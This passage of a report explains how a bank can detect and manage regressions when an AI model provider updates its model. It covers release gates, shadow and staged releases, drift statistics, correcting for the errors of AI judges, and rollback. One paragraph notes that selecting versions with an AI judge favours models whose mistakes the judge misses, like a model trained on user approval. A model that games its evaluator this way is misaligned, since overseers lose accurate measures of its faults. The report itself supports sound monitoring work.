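An expert can read the 24 changed answers in about two hours and see whether the 14 new failures have something in common, such as joint accounts. The bank can't save much by testing only the questions most likely to go wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined six updates to open models and found no signal that reliably predicted which correct answers would become wrong.

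### Release gates

A release gate turns test results into a decision about whether to release a build. The best account of one in use is Maiorano's *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), which describes 38 runs of a gate over more than 20 internal releases of a marketing assistant. The gate required, among other things, that at least 80 per cent of tasks succeed, 95 per cent of safety tests pass and 80 per cent of answers that need a source cite one. It held a build for a person to decide if the build narrowly missed a target, and rejected any build that scored below 70 per cent of a target.

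The gate rejected two builds, both because too few of their answers cited sources. It would have released them without that measure, which is a good argument for setting several separate targets. However, some of the limits were generous. A build that passed only 70 per cent of its safety tests would have gone to a person for a decision instead of being rejected outright. The evidence that the two builds were seriously faulty comes from the gate's own scores. Both were stopped before release, so nobody knows whether either would have harmed a customer.

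In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose that a deployer handle provider updates by writing down what its product must do, testing each type of risk separately and blocking any update that fails. They tried this by hand on Anthropic's chat website with 25 programming prompts and seven Claude models, running each prompt three to five times. Database and login code stayed stable, but structured data often came back in a different form, and one model wrote JavaScript instead of Python.

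One database function passed every test with Sonnet 4 one day and failed one test the next, and Chishti and colleagues suspect an unannounced change. But some of their prompts passed in one run and failed in another anyway, so a single failure is very weak evidence of a change. They also acknowledge that they chose their pass marks by intuition.

Two other papers mainly propose designs. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) divides the risks into factual errors, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy and security, bias, instability after changes, and misuse. It matches tests to each risk and applies the scheme to one help assistant on a clinical research platform. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) proposes a score that subtracts the costs of computing, human review and expected failures from a system's benefits. It also sets fixed limits on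 severe failures, so a better average can't make up for them. This is sensible for the bank, because ten better answers about fees don't compensate for revealing one customer's balance.

A gate's results also need to include the smallest decline it could have detected. Kaplan calculates this as 2.8 standard errors, the size of change that a test at the 5 per cent level detects 80 per cent of the time. In Kaplan's experiments, the smallest detectable change with 30 questions in six wordings each was about three percentage points for a model that nearly always gave the desired answer, and between 6.5 and 11 points for less consistent models. With a set of 35 harmful requests, the smallest detectable drop was 11 to 23 points, so a safety test of that size can easily miss a ten-point decline.

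Most of the noise came from the models and little from the AI system that scored them, so extra questions improve precision more than a better scorer would. When Kaplan compared each of 40 model configurations with itself on one set of questions, only two comparisons wrongly suggested a change. That is about what chance would produce, and it is good evidence that the instrument is well calibrated. But Kaplan tested two small open models and created the changes by training them, so the instrument's performance on a provider's real updates is unknown.

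### A standard that holds over many updates

Just as false alarms add up over repeated checks, so does the chance that a bad update wrongly passes the gate. Sun and colleagues solve this by setting one allowance for the system's whole life and dividing it among the updates. Leaving aside a small reserve, update number r receives the share

6 / (π² r²)

and these shares add up to one however many updates there are. Suppose the bank accepts a 5 per cent chance of ever approving a version that fails on 1 question in 1,000 or more. By this rule the first update would need about 3,500 clean trials and the tenth about 8,100, compared with 3,000 for a single test. The requirement therefore grows slowly.

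Sun and colleagues tested their method on AI systems that analyse data, with another AI model proposing ten updates in each run. One system decided whether two drug products deliver the same dose to the body, with a target false positive rate of at most 5 per cent. Unchecked updates raised the rate to as much as 9.8 per cent, but with the method it never went above 4.5 per cent. The system also kept 82 per cent of the statistical power that the best valid updates could have provided.

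A fixed benchmark, the traditional alternative, let through an unacceptable version in four of 20 runs. In a second example, about whether to launch product features, it let none through. The case against fixed tests is therefore weaker than the theory might suggest.

The method needs new test cases with known correct answers for every update. Sun and colleagues could simulate drug studies in which the right decision was known, but the bank can't generate realistic customer questions and their correct answers so easily. The guarantee also requires either a model that the provider keeps fixed or a limited set of analysis steps that the bank can check in advance.

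### Running the new version unseen

In a shadow deployment, the old version continues to answer customers while the new one receives a copy of their questions and produces answers that customers never see. The bank can test the new version on what people currently ask, including subjects missing from the 300 questions. If the bank copies only 1,000 conversations, the extra model cost is small and experts can read both answers wherever the outcomes differ.

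The test is less realistic after the first reply, because the customer's next message responds to what the old version said. The bank also has to block the new version's actions, or both versions might refund the same fee. The test may send customers' data to another model, so the privacy team has to approve it. The bank can't run the test after a silent update, because the old version is gone by the time the bank suspects a change.

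Shadow running, in which a monitor has no power to act, is also useful for testing the monitor itself. In *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), a new monitor for a working AI agent raised a false alarm on its first day in shadow because it mistook a legitimately repeated star rating for a fault. The developers corrected the rule, and the monitor raised no alarms during the next 26 days. That is good evidence that false alarms are not frequent, but no evidence of how many real faults the monitor would catch.

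### Staged release and drift statistics

Next, the bank gives the new version to a small random share of customers, which engineers call a canary release. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes how developers tested a large conversational assistant by replaying past requests, then released it to a small share of traffic, and then expanded by region and language. They kept the previous system available throughout and logged each component separately, so they could undo one part without undoing the rest.

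A random split also helps because customers' questions can change from one week to the next, which distorts a comparison of successive weeks. If the bank raises a fee on Tuesday, customers of both versions will ask about it. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that staged release is standard for software but has had little formal study for models whose inputs are shifting. Running both versions at the same time removes much of the distortion from shifting inputs, but it is possible only if the provider still offers both.

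Suppose the assistant handles 100,000 conversations a month, and 10 per cent of customers get the new version for three days. That gives about 1,000 conversations, which the bank compares with 1,000 from the old version over the same days. Software can record without expert help whether the assistant answered, passed the customer to staff or refused. Credit modellers often summarise such a change with the population stability index, which adds up the following over all the categories:

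(q − p) × ln(q / p)

Here p is a category's old share and q its new share.

| Outcome | Old version | New version | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 80% | 70% | 0.013 |
| Escalated to staff | 15% | 18% | 0.005 |
| Refused | 5% | 12% | 0.061 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.080 |

By convention, an index below 0.1 means no substantial change, and an index of 0.25 or more means a substantial one. Under these thresholds, the bank would raise no alarm even though refusals have more than doubled. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) reports the criticism that the thresholds ignore sample size and the number of categories.

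A chi-squared test avoids this mistake because it compares the counts with those expected if both versions behaved alike. With 1,000 conversations from each, a difference this large would occur by chance about once in 200 million times. At that sample size, an index above roughly 0.012 would be unusual for an unchanged assistant, but with only 100 conversations from each, an unchanged assistant would exceed 0.1 about 8 per cent of the time. A very large sample will make even trivial changes statistically significant, so the bank should decide beforehand how large an increase in refusals it would act on.

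Żatuchin recommends using the stability index and a test that compares whole distributions to check dated model versions over time, and discloses a link to a company that sells a product based on the paper's method. The paper's own drift test used a data field that turned out to count how often the word "Research" appeared in each answer. Żatuchin has since corrected the paper and withdrawn several results. The bank's outcome counts can also miss errors, since a confident reply with the wrong fee still counts as "answered".

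Somebody has to read the replies to find wrong answers. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends giving a new version 5 to 10 per cent of traffic for 24 to 48 hours. At 5 per cent for two days, the assistant's new version would handle about 330 conversations, which experts could read in 28 hours. If the rate of seriously wrong answers had doubled from 1 to 2 per cent, an alarm set at seven such answers would go off only about half the time. If the rate had not changed, the alarm would still have a 5 per cent chance of going off. A short staged release therefore detects large failures well but often misses moderate ones. It also limits the damage from such a doubling to about three extra wrong answers, compared with 67 if all users had received the new version for those two days.

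### Sampling after the full release

Once all customers have the new version, experts keep reading random conversations. Instead of judging each sample alone, the bank can accumulate small excesses with a cumulative sum:

S_new = max(0, S_old + failures − 18)

If an assistant normally fails in 15 of 300 sampled conversations, the sum usually stays near zero while that rate holds. If the failure rate rises from 5 to 8 per cent, the sum grows by about six with each sample, and an alarm set at 15 goes off after about three samples. False alarms are much rarer than with a separate test each time, but the bank would need about three months to notice the change with monthly samples. With weekly samples it would need about three weeks, and 25 hours of reading per week.

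The bank should also keep separate results for each type of question. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, created a mild decline in one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected it at any of three sampling rates, while separate monitors with the same budgets did. However, rare topics will have few sampled conversations.

### What an AI judge's flags are worth

An AI judge can save experts most of the reading, but many of its flags may be false. Suppose it examines 10,000 answers, of which 100 (1 per cent) are seriously wrong. If its sensitivity is 90 per cent, it flags 90 of those 100. If its specificity is 95 per cent, it also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 9,900, or 495 answers. Only 90 of its 585 flags, about 15 per cent, are correct.

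The share of flagged answers, 5.85 per cent, is also almost six times the true failure rate. If the bank knows how often the judge makes mistakes, it can correct the estimate:

failure rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With these figures, the result is 0.0085 / 0.85, or 1 per cent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how to estimate both properties from answers that people have labelled, and how to include the uncertainty of those estimates in the result. The uncertainty is large for rare failures. If the bank estimated the specificity from 1,000 good answers, the corrected failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 2.6 per cent.

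The bank can get a better estimate if experts read all 585 flagged answers and a random 500 of the others. If they confirm 90 failures among the flagged answers and find none in the random sample, the unflagged answers contain at most about 56 failures at 95 per cent confidence, so the overall failure rate is between 0.9 and 1.5 per cent. This takes 90 hours instead of the 833 needed to read everything. A random sample of the same total size, chosen without a judge, would give a less precise estimate and find only about 11 failures to learn from.

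A judge can agree with experts on most answers and still miss serious failures. If five of 100 answers are unsafe and the judge passes all 100, it agrees with experts 95 per cent of the time but catches none of the unsafe answers. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which judges giving a pass or fail verdict passed 89 to 100 per cent of the answers that physicians considered unsafe. In another, judges could barely distinguish a complete clinical note from the same note with a fact removed. The bank should therefore test whether its judge detects omissions, such as a missing exemption from an overdraft fee.

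If the bank also uses the judge to choose between versions, it will tend to pick those whose mistakes the judge misses, much as a model trained on users' approval did well in OpenAI's user trial. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that people compare the chosen version with the old one on cases that weren't used to make the choice. Their requirements are reasonable but untested. They also cite a review of 49 healthcare studies that used AI judges, 13 of which had no validation by human experts.

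### When the judge changes too

The judge is usually another provider's model, which can also change without notice. If an update lowers its specificity from 95 to 93 per cent, the share of flagged answers rises from 5.85 to 7.83 per cent. A rise in the assistant's failure rate from 1 to 3.3 per cent would produce the same increase, so the bank might abandon a good new version.

Li separates the two causes with a fixed set of answers that people have already graded and that the current judge regularly grades again. Since the answers never change, a shift in the judge's scores on them must come from the judge. If the fixed set and the live scores both trigger alarms close together, Li's rule is to attribute them to the judge.

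The alarms work like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The monitor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and multiplies it after each observation. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent, however often staff check it. Repeating an ordinary test after every observation does not limit false alarms in this way. In Li's experiments, the usual rolling test raised a false alarm in 75 per cent of data streams where nothing had changed.

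Li then replaced the judge with a different Gemini model, and the monitor correctly identified the judge as the source of the change in all 60 runs. When Li instead gave the judge stricter instructions, the monitor was right in 110 of 120 runs, and in all 240 on a second dataset. The more sensitive version of the monitor costs about 64 per cent as much as having an expensive judge grade everything, and a less sensitive version costs 21 per cent. These are strong results, though Li staged the changes and used existing datasets instead of a live product.

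The fixed answers can't detect every problem with a judge. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can agree less with people when the cases change. If customers begin asking about a new type of account, the judge may grade answers about it badly while still grading the old answers as well as before. The bank still needs experts to grade some recent conversations.

### Rolling back

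An alarm is useful only if someone has the authority to act on it. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends deciding, before a staged release begins, what will stop it and who can stop it. It also warns that restoring the old version does not reverse effects outside the system. If the new version gave 20 customers seriously wrong advice, the bank still has to find those conversations in its logs and contact the customers.

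The provider gives 60 days' notice before retiring a version, so if a full validation takes eight weeks, four days remain for the staged release. Once the old version retires, the bank can no longer roll back to it. The bank would do better to start validating the successor when it becomes available than to wait for the retirement notice. It could also validate another provider's model as a backup, though this would require a second round of testing. After a silent update, its only immediate options may be to use that backup or to switch the assistant off and send customers to staff.

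### The missing evidence on harm

Chauvin and colleagues monitored real services, but they measured changes rather than harm to users. Tests of Maiorano's gate, Li's monitor, and Sun and colleagues' decision rule did not measure harm to customers or patients either. These controls could plausibly reduce harm, but nobody has established by how much.

A direct trial of the controls would be expensive. If they halved the rate of seriously wrong answers from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, researchers would need about 47,000 graded conversations with the controls and 47,000 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Experts would spend about 3,900 hours reading each group's conversations. The trial would also need many organisations, because the controls matter most after a bad update and any one bank may see few of them.

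Testing monitors on past faults takes less work. Anthropic has published the dates of its 2025 serving faults, and some deployers presumably still have their conversation logs from that August and September. They could run their current monitors on those logs and count how many customers received a bad answer before the first alarm.
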